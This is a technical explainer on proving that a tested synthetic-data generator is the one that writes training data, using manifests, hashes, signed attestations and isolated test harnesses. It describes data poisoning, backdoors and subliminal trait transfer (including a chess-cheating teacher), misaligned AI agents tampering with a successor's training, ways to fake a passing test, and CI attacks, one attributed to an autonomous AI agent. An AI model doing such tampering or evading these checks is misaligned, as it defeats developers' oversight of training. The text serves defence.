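# Ensuring that the tested synthetic-data generator is the one that produces the training data

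## What a passed comparison test leaves unproved

Synthetic training data is text that a language model writes to train another model or a later version of itself. A synthetic-data generator is the system that produces this text. It includes everything that shapes the finished records: the language model, the prompts, the settings, the input documents, the serving software and the filters that select which outputs to keep.

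Developers often change synthetic-data generators. A careful developer first tests each change with a differential test, which runs the current and proposed generators on the same inputs and compares their outputs. A pass is evidence only about the version tested, so if a different version writes the training data, that version is untested. The usual remedy, which comes from software security, is to compute a content hash (a short value derived from a file's bytes) for the generator and require the same value at the test and in production. Matching hashes show that the generator in production is the one that passed, but not that it is harmless, because a generator that writes subtly poisoned records also has a valid hash.

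### From seed input to selected record

*NeMo Data Designer* (Greco, Mulepati and colleagues, 2026) describes a current generator, a pipeline built with NVIDIA's open-source framework of the same name. It produces text-to-SQL data, which teaches a model to turn a plain-language request into a database query. The pipeline first draws an industry, a difficulty level, a writing style and several other attributes from set distributions and puts them into prompts. A model then writes the request, a database layout with deliberate distractor tables, and finally the query, with each stage building on the one before. Validators check that the query fits its SQL dialect, and five language-model judges score its quality. One run produced 300,000 candidates and kept 96,500.

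The filtering that rejected 68% of the records also helps determine the training data. Greco and colleagues write that synthetic data "is selected, not merely generated". Lowering one judge's threshold changes which records are used for training, even if the model and prompts stay the same.

In a simpler case, a 70-billion-parameter model writes one million records of about 500 tokens each (a token is a word or a piece of one). Each record is an instruction with its response. An employee who wants shorter answers proposes adding one sentence to the prompt template, the fixed text into which the pipeline inserts each seed input.

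Reading all the output is not a practical substitute for checking the generator's version. A million records come to 500 million tokens, or very roughly 375 million words. At 250 words a minute, one person would need 25,000 hours to read them, which is more than twelve working years. Reading only a sample could miss the few bad records needed to do harm. Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, cite a finding by Anthropic researchers that 250 malicious documents were enough to plant a backdoor (a hidden behaviour that a trigger sets off) in models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters. That number may not carry over to instruction records, but it gives an order of magnitude. If 250 of the million records were bad, a random sample of 1,000 would contain at least one of them only about 22% of the time.

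The reader would then have to recognise it, which can be hard. In *You Didn't Have to Say It like That*, Gisler, He and Qiu (2026) gave GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model, a system prompt (a standing instruction) to love dolphins and had it paraphrase sentences unrelated to animals. They discarded every paraphrase that a judge scored at 0.95 or lower for fidelity, along with any containing telltale keywords. Then they fine-tuned a fresh copy of the model on 10,000 of the remaining paraphrases. That copy named dolphins as its favourite animal 19.1 percentage points more often than a copy trained on paraphrases from an unprompted model. When the source sentences attacked dolphins, the shift was still 18.1 points. The effect was strong for only two of the five animals they tested.

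In that experiment, neither the filters nor a search for overused words found a cue in the records that would explain the shift. The cause was a few lines of plain English in the generator. Gisler and colleagues suggest tracking where data came from and evaluating the generating model directly, since filtering the content did not stop the transfer.

How far this effect reaches is in serious dispute. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) studied it in small open models trained on number sequences. LoRA is a form of fine-tuning that trains a small add-on and leaves the original weights unchanged. The effect rose and then fell as they enlarged the add-on, and it disappeared when they trained all the weights. It also mostly vanished when the system prompt at evaluation differed from the one in training. OpenAI does not disclose how its fine-tuning service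 works, so outsiders cannot tell whether the dolphin result is also a LoRA artifact. Deliberate attacks are a separate matter. Banerjee and Aarne point to one, Phantom Transfer, in which a judge with a full description of the attack still failed to filter out the poisoned samples. Even if hidden traits turn out to be fragile, the volume of the data and the rarity of bad records remain good reasons to approve the generator instead of the records.

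In the differential test of the employee's edit, the test harness (the code, inputs, thresholds and machines that run the test) feeds the same few thousand seed inputs to the current generator and the proposed one. It compares the two sets of records on simple measures such as length, refusal rate and the share that the filters reject. It also measures the distance between the sets, using vectors from an embedding model, and a judge scores paired outputs. The thresholds have to allow for the small differences that random sampling causes even between two runs of an unchanged generator. The edit should make answers shorter and change little else, and the harness reports a pass if the results show this.

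### Hash, manifest, attestation and gate

The SHA-256 function turns a file of any size into a content hash of 64 characters. Adding a comma to the template changes the hash completely. Nobody has found two different files with the same SHA-256 hash. The older MD5 function no longer offers that protection. SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts), an industry specification for protecting software on its way from source to user, warns of attackers who craft a malicious file with the same MD5 hash as a harmless one.

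A generator consists of many files, so its developer needs a manifest, which lists every component with its content hash, including many components besides the model and the prompts. Hashing this list gives one value that identifies the whole generator. The employee's sentence changes the template's hash and therefore the manifest's hash, so the approval for the old value no longer applies.

An attestation is a signed statement about a particular artifact, which it identifies by hash. An example is "the generator with this manifest hash passed this differential test on this date." The signature establishes who made the statement, but the statement may still be false, and anyone who obtains the signing key can sign a false one.

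A gate is an automatic check that stops a job from starting, or data from loading, unless the required attestations match. Hashes and attestations without gates only help investigators afterwards.

### The four claims

A safe approval rests on four claims, and the word "pass" in a test report establishes none of them by itself:

- The test ran on the version that the employee submitted.
- The test and its judge were sound.
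- The approved version made the data.
- The training job read that data and nothing else.

Hashes are well suited to checking most of what a passed comparison test leaves unproved, because they show whether two files are the same. They can show whether the tested template is the submitted one, and whether the data that reached training is the data that left the generator. They can also identify the exact files in the test harness, but someone still has to judge whether those files make a good test.

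The harness can test the wrong version if it fetches the template by branch name, because people can point a branch at different contents over time. An employee could submit a harmful template, point the branch at a clean one while the test runs, and point it back afterwards. SLSA lists a similar attack, in which an attacker moves a release tag onto a malicious version of the code. The same failure can also happen by accident. If the harness uses a cached copy of the old template instead of the new one, it compares the current generator with itself and accurately reports that it found no meaningful difference.

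The test can be unsound even if the generator's files remain as submitted. If the employee can edit the list of test inputs, she can delete the medical questions, and a template that distorts only medical answers will then pass. She can also get it to pass by loosening a threshold or tampering with the judge. In the software version of this attack, someone changes the expectations that a verifier checks a package against. SLSA addresses this by requiring authorisation for such changes, for instance a second person's review.

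An unapproved version can reach production even when a company has a review process. A public example involves a chatbot rather than a data generator. In May 2025, Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, gave answers that brought up theories of "white genocide" in South Africa. According to Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025), the company blamed an unauthorised modification and said that someone had got around its review process for prompt changes. VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout* gives more of the company's statement, which describes an early-morning change that directed the bot to give a specific response on a political topic. People could see Grok's answers and complain, but a similar change to a data generator could be harder to notice because the training records it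 produces may never have a human reader.

With data generators, the same result can come about less noticeably. In NeMo Data Designer, a prompt refers to its model by an alias, and a developer can point the alias at a different endpoint without changing the prompts. Greco and colleagues present this as a convenience, but they also note that outside services can change independently of the dataset's specification. A reviewer could therefore confirm that the prompts are identical to the approved ones while a different model writes the records. The generator can also change partway through a long run. If the job in the running example crashes after 400,000 records and another team upgrades the serving software before it resumes the next day, the dataset will come from two generators, only one of which passed the test.

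Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) documents two accidents involving the data that training jobs actually read. In the first, early versions of the model complied with clearly harmful instructions in system prompts. The company had mistakenly left out the only fine-tuning dataset that contained harmful system prompts, though it did not think this was the sole cause. In the second, about 150,000 published transcripts from one of the company's own experiments had ended up in the pretraining data, without the system prompts that explained their fictional setting. As a result, the model sometimes referred to an invented chicken company as if it had been involved in its training. In both cases, strange behaviour in a partly trained model led the company to the cause. A gate that compares the training job's inputs with an approved list would have caught the omission earlier, but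 it would have caught the transcripts only if they were not on the list.

### The threat model

The controls assume a change author, human or AI, who can propose changes to the generator and has some access to production but does not control every system. The employee in the example can start generation jobs and write to the storage that holds the records, but she cannot sign test results or turn off the gate in front of training. She might be acting on her own initiative, a thief might be using her password, or an AI agent might be working with the same permissions. The gate works the same way in all three cases because the permissions are the same.

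Banerjee and Aarne count insiders and misaligned AI agents among the main threats to the integrity of AI systems. Records like those in the example are used in post-training, which shapes a model's behaviour after it has learned from large amounts of raw text. Most post-training data comes from private sources, so poisoning it mostly requires inside access, and an insider can study the filters and write records that get past them. Banerjee and Aarne also suspect that companies vet this data less strictly than text from the public web. They include AI agents because AI companies already use models for coding and want to automate research as well, which would give a misaligned model many chances to tamper with its successor's training.

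There is little public evidence of insiders attacking training. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) cites a Chinese news story, via Reuters, about an intern who allegedly sabotaged model training by changing code, but says few details are available. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) notes that even leading developers acknowledge they cannot yet defend against sophisticated insiders, such as those working with a state's intelligence service.

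Hashes and gates limit what one account can do alone, but they do not close that gap. They assume that an attacker has only partial control. That assumption fails if an executive can override the security rules everywhere, or if two trusted people agree to approve each other's bad changes. SLSA openly leaves the second problem unsolved.

The same checks also catch accidental drift, and most mismatches will probably have dull causes, such as a stale cache or an automatic upgrade. A plain text file of hashes, compared at the start of every job, would find most drift because nobody is trying to hide it. But an employee who wanted to swap the generator could edit that file. Stopping her requires signatures made with keys she cannot reach and gates she cannot turn off. A mismatch alone does not show whether the change was accidental or deliberate, since a saboteur can make a swap look like a forgotten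 update. The job should therefore stay stopped until someone has found the cause.

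## Listing and hashing everything that shapes the generated data

Comparing hashes at the start of a job detects changes only in the items the manifest lists. If something that shapes the records is missing from the manifest, it can change without causing a mismatch, and the gate will let the job run.

Chang and Zhu (2026), in *Generation Provenance Before Behavior Attribution*, describe gaps of this kind in a private system they audited, which produces synthetic Japanese speech about handovers in care settings. The system starts from 32 scenarios written by people. Models turn these into notes and checklists of facts, and then into Japanese text in a spoken style. A model-based check compares the text with its source, and a speech synthesiser reads it out in several voices.

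An auditor could trace a trained model's output to the exact finished dataset behind it. Two versions of the dataset, with 221 and 313 clips, had permanent revision identifiers, and the smaller was an exact subset of the larger. Two training runs had used the same 182 clips, and the stored outputs covered exactly the 39 clips held back for testing.

The records identified the generating models by floating aliases, which can point to a different model from one week to the next. Individual clips had no record of the speech engine or code version that produced them, and the prompt for the checking model had no version number. Several different histories would have left the same records, so Chang and Zhu conclude that exact attribution to upstream sources is not yet possible. They also argue that no later analysis can recover a link that nobody recorded.

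The audit covers one small pipeline with about an hour and a half of reviewed speech, so it cannot show how common such gaps are. But all of these gaps were in the generator, the part that a differential test is used to approve.

### Moving names and content hashes

A floating alias is a name whose target can change, such as the tag "latest" or a branch in a code repository. Floating aliases are convenient because nobody has to edit configuration files whenever a component improves, but nobody can tell from the alias alone which contents a job used.

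The remedy is to look up each moving name once, before the differential test, and record the hash of what it points to. The test and the production run then both fetch by hash. If the production job looked up the name again, it could pick up an edit made in the days since the first lookup. The readable name can stay in the manifest beside the hash.

The data at a web address can also change. *Sentry* (Gan and Ghodsi, 2025) cites a finding by Carlini and colleagues that, when a dataset consists of links, anyone who obtains an expired domain can replace the data at its addresses. A dated model version from an outside supplier is more stable than an alias, but the customer must still rely on the name because she never receives the weights and so cannot hash them.

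### The model and the text it reads

The weights are the numbers a model learns in training. In the running example they take up 140 GB, with two bytes for each of 70 billion parameters. Someone who replaces them can change every record, or only the records on one subject. Google (2025) describes alterations ranging from a slight change in behaviour to backdoors that only specific inputs trigger. It adds that an attacker can exploit the file format to make a saved model run hidden code. The manifest should list the hash of every weight file and of the configuration files beside them.

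Many generators also load an adapter, usually a LoRA add-on in a separate file. *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (Spoczynski and Melara, 2025) calls for checks that cover the base model, the adapter and the link between them. Listing both in one manifest does this. The adapter's settings also affect the generated data. In LoRA, the software multiplies the add-on by α/r before adding it to the weights, where r is the add-on's rank (roughly, its size) and α is a number the developer chooses. Doubling α doubles the add-on's contribution without changing either weight file.

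The tokenizer's files belong in the manifest with the model's weights. The tokenizer splits text into the tokens the model reads and turns the model's output back into text. If someone changes its files, it might split a drug name differently, or fail to recognise the token that ends an answer, so that answers run on until they hit the length limit.

A chat template is the pattern that marks where the system prompt ends, where the user's message begins and where the model should start to answer. It often sits inside the tokenizer's configuration, where people who edit prompts rarely look. Templates can also add text. For example, the Qwen model that Nief and colleagues studied has a default system prompt that gives its name and maker. One extra sentence in that default prompt would change what the model reads for all million records without changing the prompt folder. A developer can hash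 both the template and the complete text that the model receives for a few fixed seed inputs. The second hash would also expose an inserted date or a stray default.

People change the system and task prompts more often than any other component. The dolphin experiment of Gisler and colleagues showed how much a few lines of system prompt can affect the data. Many teams keep prompts in a database or an online editor, where anyone with access can edit them without touching the code. It is safer to export the prompts to files before the test and have production read only those files.

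Few-shot examples are sample answers in the prompt that show the model what to produce. The model tends to copy their length and tone, and sometimes their mistakes. If the code picks examples at random or searches a store for similar ones, the manifest must include the whole pool, the selection code and the random seed.

Seed documents supply the subject matter. Adding or removing some of them changes what the records are about, and a planted document can contain instructions that the model follows. Listing a million documents line by line would make the manifest clumsy, so it can instead record the root hash of a Merkle tree. The software hashes each document, then hashes the results in pairs, and repeats the pairing until one root hash remains, which takes 20 rounds for a million documents. Changing any document changes the root, and updating the tree requires recomputing only the 20 or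 so hashes on the path from that document to the root. Sharif proposes a signed root of this kind for training corpora in an Internet-Draft, a document that anyone can submit to the Internet Engineering Task Force and that is not a standard.

### Settings, software and filters

Sampling settings control how the model picks each token from its list of probabilities. They include the temperature (a higher value makes unlikely tokens more likely), the maximum length and the random seed. A lower length limit could cut answers off mid-sentence. Settings can also have less visible effects. Nief and colleagues found that the temperature during data generation changed how strongly a hidden preference passed to the next model, and that the seed for generating the data mattered much more than the seed for training on it. The manifest should include a file listing every setting, including those left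 at their defaults, because a software upgrade can change a default.

The serving software loads the model and runs it. Its version, the numerical precision and the processor type affect how the machine rounds intermediate results, and small rounding differences can change the words the model generates. The software can also cause larger changes by adding a steering vector, a fixed set of numbers that pushes the model's internal activations in one direction as it generates text. This changes the model's behavior but not its weight files. Teams usually package serving software as a container image, which they can fetch by its hash instead of its tag. The launch options, precision and processor type go into a text file in the manifest.

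Orchestration code chooses seed inputs, fills in prompts, retries failed requests and writes the results. If someone changed the retry rule so that the code asks again whenever the model refuses, most refusals would disappear from the training data, with no edit to the model or the prompts. Git, the usual system for tracking versions of code, identifies each commit by a hash. That hash does not cover uncommitted edits on the production machine, so the manifest should hash the files that actually run.

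Filters need more manifest entries than any other component because they often contain models. The manifest has to cover each filter's code and thresholds, as well as the weights, tokenizer, template, prompt and settings of any model in the filter, as for the main model. The speech pipeline had a gap of this sort because its checking prompt was unversioned.

Dependencies are the software libraries that all this code relies on, and the libraries that those rely on. A new version of a text-parsing library might reject answers that the old one accepted, and so drop records without warning. Spoczynski and Melara observe that a compromised dependency can undermine a model's integrity, and that current verification methods check only the model, not the environment it runs in. Package managers can produce a lock file, which lists an exact version and a hash for each library. Hashing the lock file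 covers all the libraries, provided that the installer enforces the lock file.

Live inputs are the hardest to fix in advance. If the generator searches the web as it writes, a hash taken before the run cannot cover the results. A developer can run the searches first, save and hash the pages as seed documents, and then generate without a network connection. If the generator has to search during the run, the orchestration code can save and hash each result as it arrives. An investigator could later see which results the model received, but nobody would have tested those pages in advance.

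Chang and Zhu propose a shorter minimum list, which includes content hashes, the source seed and selection policy, the versions of the generator, prompt, code and renderer, the temperature, and each item's status before and after filtering. A complete manifest would make part of this easier, because writing its top hash into every record would link each record to all the version details.

### Why the weights need a hash even when the outputs look alike

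Hashing the weights is still useful when a differential test finds no difference in the outputs. The test uses a few thousand seed inputs, and a backdoor may respond to none of them. The test may also miss subliminal learning, the hidden transfer of traits through training data that the dolphin experiment showed.

Cloud and colleagues first described the effect in 2025. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, repeated their design with two small open models, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Gemma 3 4B. They used a system prompt to tell one copy of the model, the teacher, to love cats, and had it produce number sequences. After filtering out anything that might refer to cats, they used LoRA to fine-tune a fresh copy, the student, on 10,000 of the sequences. Then they asked the student 50 questions such as "What is your favorite animal?" and counted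 how often it chose the teacher's animal.

In a similar experiment by Nief and colleagues, fine-tuning the Qwen model on numbers from a wolf-loving teacher raised the share of its answers that mentioned wolves from 8.9% to 50.4%.

A letter-counting experiment in *Beyond Owls* (Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues, 2026) is closer to the running example. The researchers trained a teacher to count how often a letter occurs in a list of words, which the original Qwen3.6-35B-A3B model did correctly only 27.3% of the time. The teacher then answered 11,000 ordinary instructions, after the researchers had removed anything about counting or spelling. A student trained on those answers reached 44.1% accuracy, while a second student trained on the original model's answers to the same instructions reached 26.6%. Restricting the LoRA add-ons to one part of the network raised the first student's accuracy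 to 59.8%.

The data in that experiment were instructions with responses, like the million records in the example, and the two datasets differed only in which model wrote the responses. If someone replaced the 70-billion-parameter model with a fine-tuned copy, a test of length, refusals and topic might show very little change while the next model learned something new from the records.

Dubiński and colleagues also passed on more worrying traits to students that trained only on number sequences. One teacher answered in French whenever a prompt contained a female name. Its student answered in French on 23.5% of prompts with female names and on none with male names. Another teacher cheated at chess by tampering with the game. Its student tried to cheat in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% for the original model. The researchers had created the cheating teacher with a steering vector, which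 leaves the weight files unchanged. A hash of those files would have matched the original model's, so the manifest must include the serving software.

Both of those students learned from the teacher's probabilities for its 32 most likely next tokens, which a plain-text dataset does not contain. Text alone can also carry a backdoor, but the researchers used 4.5 million sequences for that version. In their hardest task, predicting the outputs of a random neural network, the student trained on text alone learned the format of the answers but nothing useful about their content.

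Transfer seems to require that teacher and student come from the same base model. Dubiński and colleagues report that Cloud's group found a preference for owls passed between models with a shared base but not from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model. Blank and colleagues propose that the cat prompt pushes the teacher's activations in a certain direction, which leaves slight traces in the numbers it writes. In their account, a student learns to reproduce those traces by moving its own activations the same way, but a different model represents concepts along other directions, so the same traces do not give it a preference for cats. A generator that writes training data for a later version of itself, built on the same base, meets this condition.

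The limits Nief's group found apply here too. Blank and colleagues also saw the effect only with LoRA, and in the wolf experiment an empty system prompt at evaluation cut the rate to 12.9%. The strength of the effect also varies by trait. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) reports transfer in eight new tasks, but in one of them, summarisation, a preference for whales transferred almost completely while a preference for giraffes did not transfer at all.

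Testing the trained model for a suspected trait can't reliably replace hashing. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (Zhao and Zhong, 2026) tested 30 traits at a time and found that in 75% of cases, some other trait increased more in the student than the teacher's own trait did. For instance, data from a teacher that preferred emerald could raise the student's preference for green more than its preference for emerald. Even a tester who knew exactly which trait the attacker had planted might therefore test for the wrong one.

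Filter models may also be able to pass on traits. In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, Kim and Choi (2026) had small student models write lists of invented syllables or numbers and train on the scores that a judge model gave those lists. The judge had a hidden preference for one animal. In 17 of 48 set-ups, the student's preference moved detectably towards that animal, although the student never saw anything the judge had written. The shifts were small; the paper mentions a change of about 7% in the relative likelihood of two animal names as a yardstick. Kim and Choi detected no transfer when the judge came from another model family. Their experiments used reinforcement learning, not filtering, but a filter also determines which texts a student learns from, and Zhao and Zhong cite work in which data selection passed on hidden traits.

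We don't know how much of this would carry over to full-scale training. But hashing the weights takes minutes and establishes whether two models are identical, which comparing their outputs cannot do.

### Computing the manifest

Two people who hash the same generator must get the same value. The rules therefore have to fix every detail that could vary:

1. Put all components in one directory, with settings and container hashes written out in text files.
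2. Compute the SHA-256 hash of each file's bytes.
3. Write one line per file with its path and its hash. Sort the lines by path, and use one fixed text encoding and one kind of line ending.
4. Hash the resulting text to get the top hash.
5. Sign the manifest.

If f₁ to fₙ are the files and p₁ to pₙ their sorted paths, the top hash is

H = SHA-256(p₁, SHA-256(f₁); p₂, SHA-256(f₂); …; pₙ, SHA-256(fₙ)).

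*Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), from the industry group Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), recommends much the same procedure for models. It calls the fixed layout a canonical form and the top hash a root hash. Without a fixed layout, a computer that lists the same files in a different order would produce a different top hash and a false alarm. Frequent false alarms lead people to accept mismatches without investigating. The checking program should also reject any file that is in the directory but not on the list, because the generator might load it.

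Suppose the approved version of the employee's sentence asks for "short" answers, and somebody later changes the word to "brief". Separately, suppose somebody lowers the minimum quality score from 0.8 to 0.6. The filter reads this threshold from an environment variable, a named value that the operating system hands to a program when it starts. With invented, abbreviated hashes, the results would look like this:

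| | Approved generator | One word changed in the prompt | Threshold changed in the environment variable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | 3fa1… | 3fa1… | 3fa1… |
| Prompt template | 91c0… | d27e… | 91c0… |
| Filter code | 5be8… | 5be8… | 5be8… |
| Top hash | c46d… | 08b3… | c46d… |

The edited word changes the top hash, but the new threshold changes nothing in the table, because the filter's code contains only an instruction to read the variable. The threshold change is probably more serious, since it lets records into the training data that the approved generator would have discarded. Moving the threshold into a file on the manifest makes such changes visible, as long as the filter no longer accepts the variable. Command-line options, database entries and remotely controlled feature switches cause the same problem.

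Developers can search for such gaps by running the generator on an isolated machine that has only the manifest's files and no network. If the job fails, something was missing from the list. A program that falls back on a built-in default will still run, so developers can also change each known setting in turn and confirm that the top hash changes. Both checks can miss a setting that nobody remembers.

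Hashing the weights takes nearly all the computing time. Gan and Ghodsi report that hashing GPT2-XL, which has 1.6 billion parameters, takes up to 26 seconds on an ordinary processor, depending on the hash function. At four bytes per parameter, the model is 6.4 GB, so the slowest hash function processes about 250 MB per second. At that speed, 140 GB would take nine to ten minutes. This is consistent with Spoczynski and Melara's estimate of "several minutes" for a 100 GB model.

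Splitting the files makes this much faster, because many processors can hash different pieces at once. The fixed rules must then include the piece size, since pieces of a different size give different hashes. Sigstore, an open-source project for signing software, introduces a free tool for signing models in *Taming the Wild West of ML*. In a benchmark of that tool, Sigstore used 1 GB pieces on a machine with 48 virtual processors. If each processor kept up the speed above, 140 pieces would take about 12 seconds, though the storage would have to deliver more than 11 GB per second. Gan and Ghodsi hashed models on graphics processors up to 269 times as fast as their ordinary-processor baseline.

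Hashing the weights once and trusting the result for months is risky because somebody could replace the files after the check. Spoczynski and Melara warn of this gap between checking and use, and CoSAI recommends checking immediately before the software loads the model into memory. Even if hashing takes ten minutes, that is a small delay for a job that generates 500 million tokens.

### Signing the manifest

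The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) has published a format for the signature that keeps the employee from substituting her own manifest. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes a signature file that contains a list of all files with their hashes, an optional section for notes, and one digital signature over the whole list. This file is separate from the model, so signing does not alter the model's files. CoSAI reports that NVIDIA has attached such a signature to every model it has published in its NGC catalogue since March 2025.

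Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* (2025) describes the layers of the file. The innermost is a statement in a standard format called in-toto, which pairs each path with its hash. An envelope joins this statement to its signature. The outer layer, a Sigstore bundle, adds what is needed to verify the signature, such as a public key or a certificate. In a demonstration, Red Hat signs a small IBM model, verifies the signature, deletes one configuration file and checks again. The second check fails even though the weights are intact.

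One signature over the whole list is safer than a signature on each file. Red Hat notes that users can mix files that are signed separately. In the running example, the employee could combine last year's prompt template with this month's filter. Both would have valid signatures, but no differential test would have run on the two together.

The format accepts several kinds of key. According to *model-signing 1.1.1*, the documentation for the accompanying software, the key can also be stored in a separate hardware device, which makes it harder for an intruder to copy. Sigstore recommends that the signer have no permanent key. Instead, a certificate authority checks the identity of the person or automated job and issues a certificate that lasts just long enough to sign one model. A log then records the signing, so a rogue insider cannot secretly sign a model in the company's name, provided that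 somebody watches the log for unexpected signatures.

OpenSSF designed the format for models, but it can also cover datasets and configuration files, so a developer can include prompts, thresholds and seed documents in the same bundle. Facts that are not files must be described in one. For example, a text file can state which type of processor the generator uses, but the signature protects only the text, and somebody could still run the job on other hardware.

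CoSAI's paper applies signatures to claims about integrity ("this model has this hash"), provenance ("this process made it from these inputs") and properties ("it has this test score"), each with the identity of whoever makes the claim. A signed manifest is an integrity claim about the generator, and a signed test pass is a property claim. A statement that the approved generator produced a certain batch would be a provenance claim, which neither of the other two can replace. The paper also describes three levels of maturity. The first is signing a model's files, the second links the model to the models it derives from, and the third adds detailed statements that automatic policies can check.

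CoSAI advises signing a model as soon as it exists, because an insider could tamper with it between the end of training and publication. Similarly, if the team signs a generator's manifest only after the test, the employee can swap the template between the test and the signing, and the signature will cover a version that nobody tested. It is safer to sign the manifest when she submits the change and to have the test harness recompute every hash before the test starts.

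A manifest's signature can be valid even if the manifest omits something that shapes the data, such as the filter threshold. CoSAI also states that signing does not guarantee performance, fairness or robustness. If a signer makes a false claim, CoSAI's remedy is to trust that signer less in future, which comes too late for a developer whose model has already trained on the data.

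## Keeping the comparison test out of the change author's control

A signed manifest fixes which generator the employee submitted, but a fair test of it also needs a harness that she cannot influence. Access to one part of the harness can be enough to turn a failure into a pass:

| Part of the harness | How influence over it can produce a false pass |
|---|---|
| Test inputs | Leaving out the requests that the change handles badly |
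| Baseline version | Comparing the proposed generator with itself, or with an old version that has the same fault |
| Comparison code | Dropping the worst records before computing the averages |
| Thresholds | Allowing a larger difference |
| Credentials | Signing a pass for a test that failed or never ran |
| Result store | Deleting failures, or attaching an old pass to a new manifest |

The judge and the embedding model are also part of the harness, and they raise problems of their own.

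Using the previous version as the baseline also lets a large change pass in small steps, whether or not anyone intends it. If the thresholds let the refusal rate move by up to one percentage point, ten changes in a row could each pass and together move the rate by ten points. A second comparison, with a fixed older version such as the one in use at the start of the year, would catch this.

### Test instructions from the author's own branch

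Most teams keep a program and its tests in one repository, and automatic checks often run as defined in the author's branch. This is convenient for ordinary software because an author can add a feature and its tests together. In the running example, it would let the employee change the template and loosen the threshold in the same edit.

The author of a change can still control the test even if they cannot edit the file that starts it. GitHub, the code-hosting service, gives an insecure example in its documentation. The workflow file, which tells GitHub's machines what to run, comes from the project's main branch, where an outsider cannot edit it. But one of its steps runs "make test", which reads its instructions from a file in the author's branch, where the author can put any commands. Because the workflow uses the pull_request_target trigger, it runs those commands with the project's own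 access rights. GitHub (2026) calls this pattern the root cause of multiple supply-chain incidents. Since June 2026, a new version of GitHub's standard tool for fetching code has refused the common forms of this pattern.

An attacker had used the pattern a month earlier against TanStack, a family of open-source JavaScript libraries. According to InfoQ's *TanStack Details Sophisticated npm Supply Chain Attack That Compromised 42 Packages* (2026), the attacker published 84 malicious package versions in six minutes. The attacker got in through a benchmark that ran automatically on proposed changes. According to Security Boulevard's timeline (2026), the attacker proposed a change, and the benchmark job built the code in it, which ran the attacker's script. The job then saved a poisoned 1.1 GB entry in the cache, a store of files that different jobs reuse. Two minutes later, the attacker removed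 all changes from the proposal and closed it. When the maintainers later merged unrelated work, the release job loaded the poisoned files, and the malware published the packages.

TanStack's developers had seen part of the danger. SafeDep's *Cache Poisoning Through pull_request_target* mentions a comment in the workflow file acknowledging it, and Security Boulevard reports that the workflow's author had tried to keep the benchmark job untrusted by giving it read-only permissions, but the job could still write to the cache. heise online's *After cyberattacks* reports that TanStack later removed the trigger, switched off its caches and pinned its outside tools to specific hashes.

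Signatures did not help. Tenable's *CVE-2026-45321*, an entry on the flaw, states that the attacker never modified the workflow that publishes packages. Lupin & Holmes' *TanStack Compromised* (2026) adds that the malicious packages carried valid SLSA provenance, a signed record of how a build system produced them. The record was genuine because the right job had run, but an outsider had supplied some of the files that job used. A signed record of a passing comparison test can be wrong in the same way if the change author supplies files that the test uses.

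A few months earlier, someone had broken into the repository of Trivy, Aqua Security's open-source vulnerability scanner, through a workflow called "API Diff Check". Judging by its name, the workflow compared the program's interface before and after a change, which would make it a small differential test. ARMO, a security company, attributes the break-in to an autonomous AI agent that searched repositories for workflows with this fault. Snyk, another security company, reports that the flawed workflow had been in place since October 2025. A scanning tool flagged it in November, about three months before the attack. At least 33 of Aqua's workflows used the access token that was stolen.

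The Trivy case also applies to the third-party tools that a harness uses. Aqua Security's *Ongoing Investigation and Continued Remediation* (2026) reports that the company missed some credentials when it replaced them. In March 2026 an attacker used the remaining access to redirect 76 of the 77 version tags of a tool that runs Trivy in automated jobs. The altered tool stole credentials and then ran the normal scan, so users saw the output they expected. A harness that loaded such a tool by tag could have its signing key stolen and still report an ordinary result. The harness should load its tools by hash, like the generator's components.

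A differential test has to run the change author's code, because the generator includes orchestration code and filters that she may have edited. To contain that code, the developer can split the harness across machines. The two generators run on machines that have no signing key, no network connection and no cache that other jobs read. These machines pass on only the finished records, as plain text. A separate machine, which never runs anything from the author's change, compares the records and signs the result. It takes the comparison code and thresholds from a repository that the author cannot change.

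### The harness as a trusted robot

SLSA's *Source*, the part of version 1.2 that covers changes to source code, calls automation that meets this standard a "trusted robot". An organisation authorises a trusted robot to act in explicitly defined contexts, and nobody can unilaterally influence its identity or code.

The harness is identified by its signing key. If the employee or the engineer who maintains the harness can copy that key, a signature no longer shows that a test took place. Two people have to agree on every change to the comparison program, the thresholds and the settings that launch the test, including changes made by that engineer. If he can edit the harness on his own, it is not a trusted robot, even if he never proposes a change to the generator. He might make a change as a favour to a colleague, or a thief might take over his account.

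The "explicitly defined contexts" limit the damage a faulty harness can do. The harness needs permission to read submissions, run tests and sign their outcomes, but not to edit the generator, approve its own updates or start a production run.

Several of SLSA's rules for human review also suit test results. Approval applies to the final revision, so if the employee corrects a typing error after the test, the corrected version needs another test. Approval also applies to only one context. A template's pass on customer-service questions doesn't cover medical ones, so the signed result should name the dataset used in the test. When an organisation claims that it tests every revision on a branch before accepting it, SLSA requires the source control system to enforce this. If the control lapses, the claim starts again from a later revision. For example, if somebody switches the harness off over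 a weekend to clear a backlog, the changes accepted in those two days have no valid pass, and the current baseline may contain one of them.

SLSA also lets an organisation permanently exempt a trusted robot from a policy. One of its examples is Dependabot, a program that updates software libraries, which may be allowed to merge changes without review by two people. This exemption is risky for a data generator because a library update that changes which records survive would reach production without a differential test. An automatic updater can propose new versions, but its proposals should go through the same harness as the employee's.

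SLSA recommends trusting a small number of well-protected platforms and automatically checking everything they produce. By that principle, one shared harness is better than a separate one for each team, since security staff need to examine only one system closely, but a single fault in it affects every team's results. SLSA also recommends relying on signed statements rather than inferences from a system's configuration, because such configurations are "almost impossible to get right and keep right". TanStack's benchmark job, with its supposedly read-only permissions, had one such configuration. But TanStack's malicious packages had valid provenance, which shows that signed statements are reliable only if the system that produces them is well isolated.

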